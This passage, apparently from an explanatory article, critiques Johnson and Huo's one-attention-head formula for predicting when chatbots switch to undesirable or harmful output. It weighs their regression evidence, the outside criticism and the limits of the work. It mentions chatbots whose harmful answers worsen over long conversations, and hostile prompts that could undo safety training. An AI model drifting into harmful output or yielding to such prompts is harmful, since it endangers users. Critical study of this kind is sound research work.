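An odds ratio above 1 means that a D-type reply becomes more likely as the predictor rises. Johnson and Huo argue that only a theory like theirs explains why earlier D content is the strongest predictor and length has no clear effect. But the regression uses only message labels, not internal vectors, so it can't test whether x was related to the replies. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that it tests the behaviour their theory implies and not the geometry.

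Many other explanations fit the main result. Suppose one conversation has a 60% chance of a D reply at every turn, another has a 10% chance, and no reply affects any other. The share of earlier D replies would still predict the next reply, because a high share suggests that the conversation is the one with the 60% chance. The odds ratios are also hard to compare, because a share, a yes-or-no label and a length have different units.

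In another analysis, the researchers did control for such differences, by shuffling the labels within each conversation. The correlation between neighbouring chatbot replies was 0.09 in the original order and averaged −0.07 after shuffling, so D replies did cluster in time. But 0.09 is a weak correlation, and it would be much higher if chatbots stayed in D after entering it, as the simple theory predicts. Changes of topic within a conversation could also produce clusters this loose.

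The regression found no clear effect of length, which does not fit the delayed case well. In the general formula, each B in the history reduces n* by one. A long run of desirable replies should therefore bring a switch closer, and length should matter when the share of D content is held fixed. The delayed switches the formula describes may be rare in these conversations, or other influences may hide them.

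Johnson and Huo describe the result as a prediction made 11 months in advance, because they published the formula in April 2025 and the labelled conversations appeared in March 2026. In the main text of the April paper, they state that undesirable output continues once it starts, but they don't discuss extended chats or say that the share of earlier undesirable content should matter more than length. Those predictions can follow from the formula, but the regression that tests them came later.

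Johnson and Huo also cite outside studies in which commercial chatbots gave harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers varied by topic, repeated attempts gave mixed results, and some answers became worse as the conversation went on. Johnson and Huo match each pattern to a part of the formula, but the comparison is only qualitative because nobody outside the companies can compute x for most of those chatbots. Uneven safety filters, or models that adapt to what a user seems to want, could produce the same patterns.

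### Outside criticism and the researchers' replies

Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield who was not involved in the work, told Live Science that the theory was "like explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug". Xing also objected that the simplified model can't represent safety training, that the tests used old and basic models, and that the results were not significant evidence for the conclusions. The last objection is supported by the weak baseline and the fact that the cases were not independent.

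Johnson replied that open models have the same basic design as the leading commercial ones, and that the tests included fairly large models with billions of parameters. Only one of the seven models in the timing test, Pythia-12B, had more than 410 million parameters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was used only in the temperature experiment. A shared design also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, because the formula depends on vectors that each model learns in training.

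Johnson and Huo accept in the February paper that safety training can move the basins far enough apart to make B permanently stable for a given prompt. But they argue that it can't remove the competition between dot products, so a new topic or a hostile prompt could bring the problem back. This is true of the simplified head, but in a real model it depends on whether x corresponds to what the model will output, which is still uncertain from the published tests.

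The researchers acknowledge some limits. Johnson told the science site FirstPrinciples that they don't claim to explain everything about these models, and the PNAS Nexus paper compares its theory to a paper plane, which can't capture all of modern aviation. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports that the formula works best when one good and one bad answer dominate, and less well when several answers compete. But in the same interview, Johnson says the work applies to any AI "because they're all the same".

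Some of the papers also draw legal conclusions. Restrepo and colleagues argue that fabricated case law is a foreseeable engineering risk, which would make it harder for lawyers to claim they could not have expected it. They add that professional rules already require lawyers to check what an AI writes, so their main legal conclusion doesn't depend on the formula.

No independent group appears to have replicated the timing forecasts or published a detailed technical critique of them. Huo and Johnson cite a physics study of GPT-2 by Bhattacharjee and Lee as independent work related to their one-head theory, but judging by its title, that study tests the "spin-bath view" of attention rather than tipping forecasts. A convincing replication would fix the basins and the threshold in advance and use many prompts, including some where the output stays desirable. It would also judge each switch by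 the meaning of the text, so that the prediction and the outcome no longer depend on the same inequality.
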